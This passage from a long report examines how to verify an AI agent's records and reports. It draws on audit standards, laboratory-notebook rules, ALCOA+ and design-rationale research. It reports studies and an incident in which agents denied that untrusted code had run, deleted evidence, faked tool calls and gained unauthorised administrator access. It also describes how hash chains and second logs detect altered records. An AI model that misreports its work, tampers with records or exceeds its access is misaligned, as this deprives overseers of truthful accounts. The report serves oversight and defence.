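The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) applies the paragraph to invoices. An auditor is checking a company's operating expenses, which consist of many small purchases. Suppliers email PDF invoices, and the company uploads them to its own archive without processing or altering them. None of the suppliers is a related party, meaning a business with ties to the company or its managers, and the auditor considers the risk of a serious error fairly low.

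The company gives the auditor the PDF for each purchase in the sample. After learning how the company handles the files, the auditor concludes that there is at most a remote possibility that anyone altered them enough to make them unreliable. PCAOB staff would then not object if the auditor did no separate test under part (b). The examples are the staff's views and do not bind the board.

The answer is different when the company converts what it receives. In another of the staff's examples, the company's accounting system reformats an automated feed from a bank. The auditor then has to compare a selection of the entries with bank statements already found to be reliable, or test the controls over the feed.

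Paragraph .10A would have led the auditors to ask how Bonlat's letter reached them. But it could not have replaced writing to the bank, because testing whether a document has been changed requires an original to compare it with, and Bank of America had never written one.

### What passes through the agent

When the agent supplies the proof of its own work, the finance manager is in a similar position to Satyam's auditors. Suppose the report on the 500 invoices quotes a line from the accounting database's change log: "invoice 217, old value 840.00, new value 720.00". The database wrote the original line, but a language model generated the copy, as it did the rest of the report, so the copy isn't independent evidence. Such copies are usually right, but the manager can't tell from the report whether this one is.

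Some other kinds of proof contain less of the agent's own writing, though the agent still influences them.

| What the manager receives | Its route | What may have gone wrong | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quoted log line | The agent reads the log and writes the line in its report | A wrong figure, a left-out line or an invented one | Open the entry in the log |
| A screenshot of the ledger | A tool takes the picture, and the agent chooses the page and the moment | The picture shows a test copy of the ledger, or its state before a later change | Open invoice 217 in the live ledger |
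| Test output, such as "500 of 500 agree" | The agent chooses or writes the test, runs it and reports the result | The test compares the ledger with amounts that the agent extracted wrongly | Run a test that someone else wrote, using the original invoices |
| A supplier's statement | The supplier emails it, and the agent saves it and passes it on | A missing page, or a mistake in converting the file to text | Have the supplier send it to a mailbox that the agent can't alter |

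Developers can remove the copying step fairly easily by having the agent give a log entry's number instead of quoting the entry. The program that displays the report then fetches the entry from storage that the agent can't edit, and the manager reads it as the database recorded it. The agent could still leave out a bad entry, so the manager also has to test for completeness.

The manager can also use the two parts of paragraph .10A. She would first find out which accounts can write to the invoice archive. If suppliers' emails go straight into the archive and the agent can only read them, she is in nearly the same position as the auditor with the PDFs. If the agent opens the emails and files the invoices itself, the condition that made the separate test unnecessary no longer holds.

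The same is true if the agent gives her a spreadsheet of amounts it extracted from the PDFs, because extraction is a form of processing. She could compare a random selection of the amounts with the original files. Preventing the agent from changing the files would protect the originals, but it wouldn't show that the agent had read them correctly.

### Reports that denied what the logs recorded

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with a record that the agents could not reach. The researchers gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in an isolated computer environment whose working folder contained an untrusted file. If the file's code ran, it left a harmless marker. A monitor outside the environment recorded every file that the agent or its programs created, changed, renamed or deleted. The researchers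 counted the code as having run only when the monitor's logs and the agent's command history agreed.

The code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. In 49 of the 62, the agent finished without mentioning the security problem. In its reports on the other 13, the agent mentioned the problem, but in three of them it denied that the code had run. The independent logs for those three trials recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

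A manager would probably have trusted the three false reports more than the silent ones, since an agent that raises a security problem unprompted seems careful. She would have had trouble finding the mistake by looking at the folder afterwards. The agent had deleted the marker by the end of six of the 62 trials, and four more ended with other content in its place. In one trial where the code never ran, the agent had saved its own report at the marker's location.

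Each model had only six trials, all with the same scaffolding, and some agents may have guessed they were being tested, so the figure of three out of 13 can't be used to estimate how often agents deny things in ordinary work. The comparison is more convincing, because Yang, Lu and colleagues could check each denial against a record that the agent had neither written nor passed on.

### When the developer supplies the records

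Investigators can be in the same position as the manager. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of where its evidence came from.

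OpenAI supplied both main sets of records, one of about 1.2 million entries from a shared storage area that the agents had used as a message board, and the other of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided more several times. OpenAI staff had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, they added a broader set using a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

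The investigators then tested how complete their set of transcripts was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of that activity. An auditor does much the same when testing a company's list against other company records. Such a test can detect items missing from one set of records but not items missing from both.

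OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July, which is consistent with Hugging Face's separate report that it cut off the agents' access that day. Other points depended on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages the agents had sent through the package-storage system that the board was part of. The investigators thought this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

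METR could not rule out that agents had altered the records before anyone collected them. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that stored the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July. The investigators saw no successful deletion in the transcripts they had, but they had no transcripts from the period when the agents held those permissions. They also could not rule out successful edits to the transcripts. They found faked tool calls there, all small and obvious, and acknowledged that a skilful enough edit might leave no sign.

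The material was far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, do much of the analysis. They noticed no lies in its work, but said they couldn't be sure they would have caught them. Some of the evidence reached them through OpenAI and then through another copy of a model under investigation.

None of this suggests that OpenAI held anything back. METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and the investigators learned more each time they asked for data. But there is less evidence about whether the set of records was complete than about what the records contain. An investigator could check completeness better with direct read access to the storage, or with a copy that an outside party had made during the runs.

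### If nobody meant to deceive

Whoever forged Bonlat's letter presumably wanted the auditors to believe in money that did not exist, but an agent that misquotes a log line may not be trying to deceive anyone. The three false denials could have been lies, or the agents might have lost track of what had run, and the logs don't show which. In 28 of the 62 trials where the code ran, the agent had recognised at some stage how it could run. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain every report that failed to mention that the code had run, but this doesn't establish that any agent meant to hide it.

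Direct confirmation protects against both fabrication and honest mistakes. If the manager opens the change log herself, she doesn't have to rely on the agent to reproduce the line truthfully or accurately. Comparing extracted amounts with the original PDFs also finds both kinds of error, and denying the agent permission to change the archive prevents both deliberate and accidental edits.

Deterrence does depend on motive, and the threat of prison gives no obvious protection against an agent's copying error.

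Auditors also decide where to look partly by motive, searching harder where someone would gain from a false figure. The PCAOB staff's invoice example is reassuring partly because none of the suppliers has ties to the company. That is less reassuring for the agent's work, because the agent might misread an invoice from an unrelated supplier as easily as one from a director's relative. This is another reason to keep the random sample in her plan.

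The absence of a motive would make her job easier in one respect. A forger makes the documents agree with one another, and at Parmalat someone made the letter match the ledger. An agent that accidentally writes $702 instead of $720 in its report usually leaves the ledger, the trace and the change log unchanged, so she can find the mistake by comparing them with the report. Such an agent also wouldn't invent a supplier's phone number to intercept her call.

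She can't rely on that, because the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident include tool calls that agents faked on purpose. An agent whose success depends on passing a check may have something like a reason to tamper with that check. If, according to the report, the paper supplier has agreed to the $18 price for invoice 217, the manager should ring the supplier to confirm. She should use the number in the signed contract, because the one in the report may be wrong, whether by accident or by design.

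## Records made at the time: laboratory notebooks and ALCOA+

Laboratories rely heavily on what researchers write down during the work, because nobody can reread a thermometer after the experiment has ended. An agent's run is similar, since only what was recorded remains once it ends. Some facts can still be checked later, such as a price that a supplier can confirm months after the agent has finished.

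### What the notebook rules are for

A traditional laboratory notebook is a bound book with numbered pages, so a missing page is obvious. The researcher dates each entry, which fixes the order of the work. To correct a figure, she draws a single line through it and adds the new one, her initials and the date. A reader can see both figures and judge whether the change was reasonable. She also keeps failed runs, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a good result was the only attempt or the best of twenty. A colleague who took no part in the work reads the page, signs it and dates it, so the date doesn't depend on the researcher's word alone.

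In the US, that date could decide who got a valuable patent. If two inventors filed for the same invention before 16 March 2013, the patent generally went to whoever had made it work first. An inventor who had the idea first but finished second could still win by showing steady effort since before the rival thought of it. Notebook pages were the natural evidence for these dates. For later applications, the first inventor to file generally wins, so notebooks rarely decide priority now.

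Courts also wanted evidence from someone other than the inventor, and a witness's signature proved less than many researchers assumed. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), colleagues swore that they had read and understood an inventor's notebook pages by a certain date. The appeals court held that this showed only that the pages existed by then, and did not corroborate their contents. A colleague who had watched the experiment could have testified about what was done.

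Some software developers have adopted the laboratory notebook for work with AI. The blogger lispmeister (2026) applied principles from Howard Kanare's manual *Writing the Laboratory Notebook* to a program that generates its own code. After eleven days, the project's history contained about 200 changes with labels such as "fix streaming bug". The blogger found this list useless for understanding the project's state and relied on the journal instead. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates how a complete list of changes can still be a poor record of the work.

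### How regulators turned habits into criteria

Patients can't test the tablets they take, and inspectors see only a little of how a factory makes them. Drug regulators therefore depend on the manufacturer's records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what it expects of these records in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), where CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice. The guidance uses the acronym ALCOA, for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

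ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) kept the shorter acronym in its 2018 guidance, but explained that it expects the same of companies whichever acronym they use. Some lists are longer. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (2026), for example, adds "traceable" and calls the result ALCOA++.

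| Criterion | Meaning | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who or what made each entry or change | The change log names account agent-04 for the edit to invoice 217 |
| Legible | People can read and understand it for as long as they need it | A clerk can follow "840.00 to 720.00" without special software |
| Contemporaneous | Someone or something recorded the act as it took place | The entry dates from 10:42:09, when the agent made the change |
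| Original | It is the first recording, or a copy that someone has verified | The file contains the supplier's PDF as well as the text the agent extracted |
| Accurate | It agrees with what happened | The amount owed matches the boxes that arrived |
| Complete | It includes failed and repeated attempts, and the context needed to understand them | A blocked correction appears alongside the successful ones |
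| Consistent | Its order, times and units agree | The trace and the database use the same clock |
| Enduring | It lasts as long as anyone may need it | The trace does not disappear when the agent's supplier clears old runs |
| Available | Reviewers can get it when they need it | The manager can open the trace without asking the agent for it |

A company can meet the legible, enduring and available criteria with ordinary software. Consistency takes slightly more care. If the agent's clock runs three minutes ahead of the database's, the agent appears to look up order 3382 after changing the ledger. The laboratory system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) avoids this by tying its command log, video and instrument readings to one reference clock.

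An FDA warning letter from July 2013 says that inspectors at the Indian drug maker Wockhardt had found unofficial records, torn in half in a waste area, for about 75 batches of injectable drugs. According to these records, some batches had failed visual inspection, but the official records listed the same batches as having passed. An inspector who read only the official records would have found nothing wrong. The trade magazine Contract Pharma reports that data integrity violations still appeared in the FDA's warning letters in 2018.

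The EU's rules for computer systems in drug manufacturing are in the 2011 version of Annex 11 to its manufacturing guide. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft revision, together with a new Annex 22 on AI, and accepted comments until 7 October 2025. The 2011 text applies until a final revision takes effect. Draft Annex 22 defines critical tasks as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input to perform these tasks, which would exclude language models. In less critical tasks, a qualified person would be responsible for ensuring that a language model's output is suitable.

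None of these rules cover an agent that checks invoices for a paper buyer, but the criteria are still a useful test of its records.

### Attributable to what?

The law firm Duane Morris, in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Data Integrity and Compliance with CGMP* (2019), takes "attributable" to mean traceable to a specific individual. The FDA objects to shared logins because anyone using the login could have made the entry.

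In the invoice job, "agent-04" is a credential. It shows which permissions the agent used, and the company can block it if something goes wrong, but it doesn't identify the model. If the developer replaces the model halfway through August, entries from before and after the change appear under the same name. To find out why the agent made a mistake, the company needs the versions of the model and the prompt. To find out what the agent was supposed to do, it needs the name of the person who started the run. The record should therefore include the credential, both versions and the person's name.

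Laboratories that use agents already face this problem. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited seven months of entries in a notebook that both people and agents use. Agents made 26% of the 7,710 entries. Some agents used Penkov's account, and others used an account shared by two programs. The notebook marked entries that came through the agents' interface, which distinguished Penkov's entries from his agent's. The account name alone could not do that, and it could not show which of the two programs had made an entry.

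*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a better arrangement for a robotic laboratory, in which a ledger records who requested the conditions for each measurement, which technician certified the equipment, and what the robot did on its own in between. An invoice system could similarly separate the manager's instruction, the controller's approval and the agent's own choices.

### Contemporaneous with what?

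On a long run, the scaffolding may free space in the model's context window by replacing earlier messages with a summary, which a model usually writes. If this happens after invoice 300, the context no longer contains a record of how the agent handled invoice 217, only a line such as "Invoices 201 to 250: three price mismatches corrected".

At 14:00 the agent writes its report and explains why it changed invoice 217. The explanation comes from the same run, but it is not contemporaneous with the correction. The agent reconstructed it from a summary, so anything the summary left out is either missing or a guess. The tool call recorded at 10:42:09 is contemporaneous. A note the agent wrote just before the call is also contemporaneous, as long as the scaffolding saved the note and took the time from a system clock, since the agent could type "10:42" at any hour.

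The FDA doesn't let drug companies write results on scraps of paper, copy them into a notebook and throw the scraps away. Scaffolding that deletes an agent's original messages after summarising them loses the original record in much the same way. If it saves the full trace first, the summary does little harm, because a reviewer can read the trace instead.

The MHRA does allow one person to record another's work in some circumstances, for example when a worker in a sterile area can't safely stop to write. The second person must make the record as the work happens, and it must identify both people. The scaffolding has a similar role, but while it can record the agent's tool calls, it can't record the comparisons the model makes between them. The company should therefore have the agent write a short note about each mismatch before it moves on to the next invoice.

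### Is a tool result an original?

When the agent looks up order 3382, the tool returns a copy of the purchasing system's record. That result is also the original record of what the agent received. The manager should open the purchasing system to find out what the company ordered, but she needs the saved tool result to find out why the agent chose $720, because a buyer may have amended the order after the lookup.

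Under the MHRA's guidance, a copy can replace the original if someone has verified that it contains the same information, including its context and structure, or if a validated process produced it. A saved tool result can fail to meet this standard if the scaffolding cuts off long results. An amount that the agent read from a PDF and retyped is a transcription, and is neither an original nor a true copy until someone compares it with the PDF.

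### A notebook that links each number to its file

Penkov and Shen's notebook, APS ELN, originally stored a measurement as a number next to the instrument files for the same sample, without recording which file the number came from. The researchers compared 26 numbers typed in by hand during six studies with the values the notebook's software extracted from the files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in the extracted data.

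Nobody could check the nine in this way, though they were not necessarily wrong. Other problems included a coating thickness listed as 319.4 metres. In another study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the stored file gave 8.97. The notebook did not contain enough information to show whether the file or the software had changed, or whether the researcher had picked different points on the surface.

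Agents had recorded two further studies and named a source file for every number they reported. The numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked were right. But the agents wrote all their results as free text and left the notebook's result fields empty, so a program could not easily search or recheck the results.

Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook. It now records each extracted number with the identity of its source file, the version of the software that read it, and any choice that affected the number, such as which part of a surface to measure. It labels a typed number "manual" and a number without a source "unknown". A program can repeat each extraction and flag any number that comes out differently.

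Agents used the new version to record two studies with 46 numbers in total, and all 46 numbers passed that check. A separate script, which did not use the notebook's reading software, reproduced 44 of the numbers closely and the other two more roughly.

These tests show that the numbers agree with the files, but they don't show that the measurements were accurate. In one study, the notebook recorded coating heights of 358 and 316 nanometres, which depended on the choice of two reference areas on a map of the surface. Other choices gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook also records which areas were chosen, so a reviewer can at least question the choice.

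Unlike a paper notebook, the redesigned APS ELN overwrites the old number when someone changes it and keeps only a note that a change took place. The researchers have not yet tested the new version over months of routine use, and Penkov owns the company that develops it.

### A notebook that an agent writes

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions while it works. It corrects an entry by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it. The surrounding application separately logs every tool call, including the time, the model and the files the call read or changed.

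The application also computes a hash for each file, and the hash changes if even one character in the file changes. If the agent cites a chart in its notebook and later regenerates the chart, the application can warn the reader that the entry describes an older version. When it is unclear which of two steps changed a file, the log labels the link "inferred" instead of "observed".

The log doesn't record software library versions, so a reader may be unable to repeat the analysis. It also doesn't cover work on rented remote computers, and it misses changes to a file that leave its size and modification time the same. When the details of a tool call exceed four kilobytes, the log keeps only a shortened preview.

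The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but the text describes only hashes of individual files and entries that the application adds without changing earlier ones, with no chain linking the entries. The log is a plain-text file in the project folder. The agent has no dedicated tool for writing to it, but it can run commands with all of the researcher's permissions, so it could presumably edit the log that way. The paper describes nothing that would reveal such an edit.

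Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. The assistant scored 64.5% for how well others could repeat and audit the work, and the other two scored 38.3% and 26.0%. The scoring covered the files each platform delivered but did not test the notebook or the log. The researchers work for the company that makes the assistant, and a single AI model did the scoring and could tell the platforms apart. The study therefore gives little evidence that the two records catch false claims.

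### What a hash chain can prove

If eᵢ is the text of entry i in a hash-chained log and H is the function that computes a hash, the hash stored with entry i is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Each hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes entry 435 in the trace from $720 to $702, h₄₃₅ no longer matches the text. Recomputing h₄₃₅ breaks the match at entry 436, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, which takes a computer a fraction of a second for a thousand entries. An outsider therefore needs to hold a copy of a recent hash, called an anchor. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and its own system for recording agent runs adds a trusted timestamp to each sealed record. The chain serves the same purpose as the numbered pages of a paper notebook, and the outside timestamp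 serves the same purpose as the witness's dated signature.

An anchored chain, like the colleagues in *Hahn v. Wong*, proves that a page existed by a certain date and has not changed since. It can't prove that the page is true or, as Zhao showed, that nothing is missing. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted the 28 omissions and fabrications that a hash chain failed to flag. The chain still passed verification because each record was already false when the scaffolding sealed it.

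Careful reading did not reliably find altered records either. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked models and people to pick out the altered ones. One model caught 49% and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Three human readers, judging by majority vote, caught 37%. The researchers had refined the changes until they were hard to spot, so cruder ones would probably be easier to find.

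A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a log, outside the scaffolding, of what passed between the scaffolding and the model, then compared the two records. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also revealed a fault nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which had left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs.

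### Accuracy needs a balance

Even two matching logs of an agent's messages can't show what happened in the warehouse. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a system that signs and hashes published data, and argues that the data meet the "accurate" criterion because the proof covers the exact bytes. But a wrong figure could be signed and hashed in the same way, so the proof doesn't show that the data are accurate.

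*Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) tested a liquid-dispensing robot by weighing what came out. In one attempt at 100 microlitres, the robot dispensed nothing, and in another it dispensed 90.6 microlitres. A log of commands would contain the same instruction for both failures and for the successful attempts. The researchers repeated the failed attempts but published the original results beside the new ones, as the notebook rules require.

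A reading from the balance is therefore better evidence than a log of commands that the robot dispensed a liquid. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that such a log does not distinguish: the condition the system commanded, the condition that resulted, and what an instrument observed. The observation can also be wrong. Some liquid evaporated before the balance could weigh it, so the robot's testers corrected one reading from 93.0 to 98.6 microlitres.

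The ledger entry for invoice 217 has the same weakness as a command log. Suppose the record names the agent, the model, the prompt and the manager, dates from 10:42:09, and includes the original order and every failed attempt. The company stores it safely, and anyone with permission can read it. The record could meet all eight criteria other than accuracy and still give the debt as $720 instead of $648, because four of the 40 boxes never arrived. The warehouse's receiving note is the equivalent of the laboratory balance, and it is accurate only if the warehouse staff counted the boxes correctly.

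## Recording why decisions were made

An agent has to write down why it treated an invoice one way rather than another, preferably when it makes the choice. The warehouse's receiving note can confirm how many boxes arrived, but no instrument records the agent's reasons. Engineers and software designers have tried for decades to record the reasons for their decisions, with little success.

*Design rationale* is the reasoning behind a decision: the question someone faced, the options they considered, and why they chose one and rejected the others. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, use "design" broadly, for any goal-oriented process of solving a problem or improving a situation, so the term can include a decision about an invoice.

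Suppose the company runs the invoice job again a month later, and this time nobody tells the agent that the usual tolerance is one cent. Invoice 88 is for ten toner cartridges at $51 each, but the order price was $50. The supplier sets its prices in euros, and the dollar has fallen since the order. The agent accepts the 2% difference and leaves the ledger at $510.

The trace contains two look-ups and no correction, as it would if the agent had overlooked the difference. Only a recorded rationale would show that the agent noticed the difference and had a reason to accept it.

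A justification written afterwards is weaker evidence, like an auditor's oral explanation of undocumented work. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes a useful rule from American administrative law: courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. Similarly, if the AI agent noted "exchange rate" during the run, it could reasonably explain in November which rate it meant.

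### One decision in three formats

The design theorist Horst Rittel developed the *issue-based information system* (IBIS) for planning problems on which people disagree. It records an issue, the positions people take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. For invoice 88, the map might contain:

- *Issue:* What should the company pay for each cartridge?
  - *Position:* The invoiced $51.
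    - *For:* The agreed price is in euros, and the exchange rate explains the difference.
    - *Against:* A supplier could add 2% to every invoice without anyone objecting.
  - *Position:* The $50 in the order.
    - *For:* The instruction is to correct mismatches.
    - *Against:* The supplier would receive less than the agreed price in euros.
  - *Position:* Whatever the purchasing department confirms.
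    - *For:* A buyer may have agreed on a fixed exchange rate.
    - *Against:* The payment would be late.

*Questions, options and criteria* (QOC) compares all the options against the same criteria. Designers usually draw it as a diagram, with solid lines for criteria that support an option and dotted lines for those that count against it. A table can hold the same information. The question here is how to treat a price 2% above the order:

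| Option | Pays the agreed price | Avoids delay | Catches overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $51 | + | + | − |
| Change the ledger to $50 | − | + | + |
| Ask the purchasing department | + | − | + |

An *architecture decision record* is a short document that a software team writes about one important choice. It has a title and usually four parts:

> **Accept exchange-rate differences of up to 2%**
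>
> *Status:* Accepted.
>
> *Context:* The order for invoice 88 converts a euro price to $50. The supplier billed $51 at a later rate. The instruction does not define a mismatch.
>
> *Decision:* Treat a difference of up to 2% as a match if the supplier prices in euros.
>
> *Consequences:* The ledger stays at $510. Small overcharges by these suppliers may go unnoticed.

If the company later changes the rule, it marks this record "superseded" and keeps it. The decision record is the easiest of the three to read, but this one omits the options the agent rejected. The argument map includes them, although it doesn't show which position was chosen unless someone marks it.

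### Why people stopped writing reasons down

Horner and Atwood ask why so many more papers describe systems for recording rationale than report success with them. Burge's review, *Design rationale* (2008), found that the field was still uncertain after more than thirty years of research. Many projects had received little or no testing, and few researchers had studied what practitioners needed.

Horner and Atwood trace a reason's path from the person who had it to the person who needs it, and identify four kinds of barrier:

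- *Cognitive:* Designers can't consider every option, so they settle for one that is good enough. Even a perfect record of their thinking would have gaps.
- *Capture:* People forget their reasons, reach decisions in corridor conversations, or rely on *tacit knowledge*, which they have but can't easily put into words.
- *Retrieval:* Writers can't predict what later readers will ask. Free text is easy to write but hard to search, while structured records are the reverse.
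- *Usage:* Design problems differ, so a reader who finds an old reason may not know whether it still applies.

They add organisational barriers, because a company can build a good system that nobody uses.

The capture problem arises partly because the person who writes down the reasons rarely benefits from them. A designer who spends an hour explaining a choice mainly helps someone who will maintain the product years later. If the company accepts rough notes to make the designer's job easier, the later reader has to do more work and may draw the wrong conclusion from an incomplete record.

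Recording a reason can also get the writer into trouble. Horner and Atwood describe people who work around official procedures and avoid documenting it because they fear the consequences. A clerk who accepted the $51 because the queue was long would be unlikely to write that down. Making the record compulsory doesn't remove the fear. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some described coworkers falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

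The notation can be a burden too. Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997, *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*) taught QOC to about twelve software designers from one company and gave them fifteen minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. In the transcript, 31% of the speech segments were about the notation, more than about any other topic. For example, the designers argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion.

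Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used QOC again, and none expected to. This was a harsh test, since the training had lasted only about twenty minutes and no manager had encouraged them to continue. But they mostly worked on new versions of existing software, where they reused earlier designs and saw little need for the method.

### Do readers ask why?

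Karsenty (1996) gave designers documents that explained an earlier mechanical design and the reasons for it. According to Horner and Atwood, the designers asked about those reasons far more often than about anything else, but the documents answered only 41% of those questions. Sutcliffe and Ryan describe the 41% as a share of all the designers' questions, which would make it a weaker test of the recorded reasons.

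Herbsleb and Kuwana (1993) analysed real software design meetings and found that people seldom asked about rationale and mostly asked what the software was supposed to do. This is compatible with Karsenty's finding, because those designers were trying to reuse someone else's design, while people in a design meeting can often remember the reasons or were there when the team discussed them.

The finance manager might therefore rarely ask why the agent accepted $51. Her successor, or the outside reviewer for whom auditors write their files, is more likely to need the notes. A company that judges the notes by how often its current staff open them will probably underestimate their value.

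### Documents that tidy up the past

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements (1986) recommended writing a software project's documents as if the design process had been rational, much as mathematicians publish a clean proof and leave out their false starts. They accepted that no real project proceeds rationally from requirements to finished program, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers make mistakes, and facts emerge late. Their advice seems to contradict the rules for laboratory notebooks.

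They reasoned that someone who maintains a program needs to understand its design, and that the order in which its designers stumbled on their ideas is usually a distraction. They also wanted the documents to include rejected alternatives and explain why they were rejected, so that later designers wouldn't waste time on the same ideas.

This is good advice for an agent's final report, because the manager would rather read one clear rule about exchange rates than follow the agent through three changes of mind. But a tidy report is poor evidence of what happened. If the agent accepted $51 on invoice 88 and thought of the exchange rate only at invoice 300, the report would make it appear to have followed the rule from the start. The company can keep the agent's dated notes as the record of what happened and label the report as an explanation written later.

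### What changes when an agent does the writing

Agents largely remove the effort that keeps people from recording their reasons. An agent can write a note on each of 500 invoices, and it has no career that a frank note could damage. Stetsenko (2026) argues in *Lore* that coding agents already have the context of a decision when they save their work, so people only have to review the notes. The company may still be reluctant to keep frank notes, because a supplier could use them against it in a dispute.

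Lore records the reasons for a decision in a *commit message*, the text that programmers attach to each saved change to a program's code. The message has optional fields for the constraints on the decision, the rejected alternatives, the author's confidence, instructions for whoever changes the code next, and what the author did and didn't test. In Stetsenko's example, a programmer fixes a fault that logs users out, and the message records that extending the login period would have violated security policy. A later agent can read this before suggesting a longer login period.

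The message stays attached to the change it explains, an advantage over a separate document that people forget to update. But in the invoice job, accepting $51 changes nothing in the ledger, so there is no change to attach a reason to. The company would have to require a note for every decision to leave a mismatch alone. Stetsenko has not tested Lore, but proposes a six-month comparison of two teams that would measure, among other things, how often agents suggest approaches the team has already rejected.

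An agent may also fail to notice that it has made a decision. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the instruction doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the instruction but produce meaningfully different code. The 2% tolerance meets these conditions if we replace the code with the agent's treatment of the invoices.

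AssumptionMiner uses a language model to list the assumptions in generated code, and records each one's description, category, severity, alternatives and relevant lines of code. Wu tested it on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, using the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when it only had to identify the right category of assumption, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision as the answer key.

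GPT-4o drafted the answer key, and people verified only a small part of it, so the scores are approximate. Models missed assumptions that left few clues in the code, and sometimes listed assumptions the code didn't contain, such as a rule that login tokens expire after an hour. An agent's list of its own assumptions could also leave out the 2% tolerance or include a check it never made.

Tacit knowledge remains a barrier because the agent can't record what nobody told it. The one-cent tolerance was common knowledge in the accounts department, but it wasn't in the instruction. The agent could write a complete and sincere note and still record only that the instruction didn't define a mismatch.

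Sometimes the missing reason is in another document. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) examined 63 code changes in five open-source projects, along with the linked bug reports, discussions and reviews. No single type of document consistently contained all the reasons. The message for one change recorded only that the programmers were dropping support for a network feature. Two bug reports about crashes explained why the change was needed, and one also listed the alternatives developers had considered.

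The researchers built a tool called Argus to collect and summarise the scattered reasons. On 50 changes set aside for testing, it found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it selected were relevant. Twelve programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar changes, though the study doesn't establish that the summaries reduced their mistakes. A similar tool might find the one-cent tolerance in an old email to the accounts department, but not if people had only mentioned it in conversation.

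An agent can fill in structured fields with little effort, which may make its notes easier to find because the company can search them by supplier or by size of difference. But if the agent explains all 500 invoices, the note on number 88 may be harder to find among hundreds that record matching prices. It would be better to require notes only where the agent had a real choice, although this depends on the agent recognising when it has one.

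### What a sufficient record contains

Brandes calls the record of a decision *sufficient* if it is true and lets a later reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again (or learn why that is impossible) and challenge it. The reader may use only the record and the items it cites.

From these uses Brandes derives ten questions. Some are familiar, such as who decided, on what material and under which rule. Others reveal gaps in the decision record for invoice 88:

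- *What does the decision not establish?* It doesn't establish that the exchange rate was correct, or that the company had agreed to bear the risk of changes in it.
- *What must stay true for it to hold?* The supplier must continue to price in euros.
- *Where can someone challenge it?* The record names nobody.

The word "accepted" in the status line also leaves open whether anyone with authority approved the rule or the agent accepted its own proposal.

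A program can check only part of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, putting one defect in each version. A standard format check caught all 51 versions that were missing a required part and none of the other 113. Three additional checks caught those 113, which is unsurprising because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

Real records were often uninformative. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms explained to an EU database why they had restricted an item. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform filled the required field for the facts with the French word for "empty", which a program that only checks for blank fields would accept. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so another reader might count a few differently. Brandes did not test whether people make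 better use of a sufficient record.

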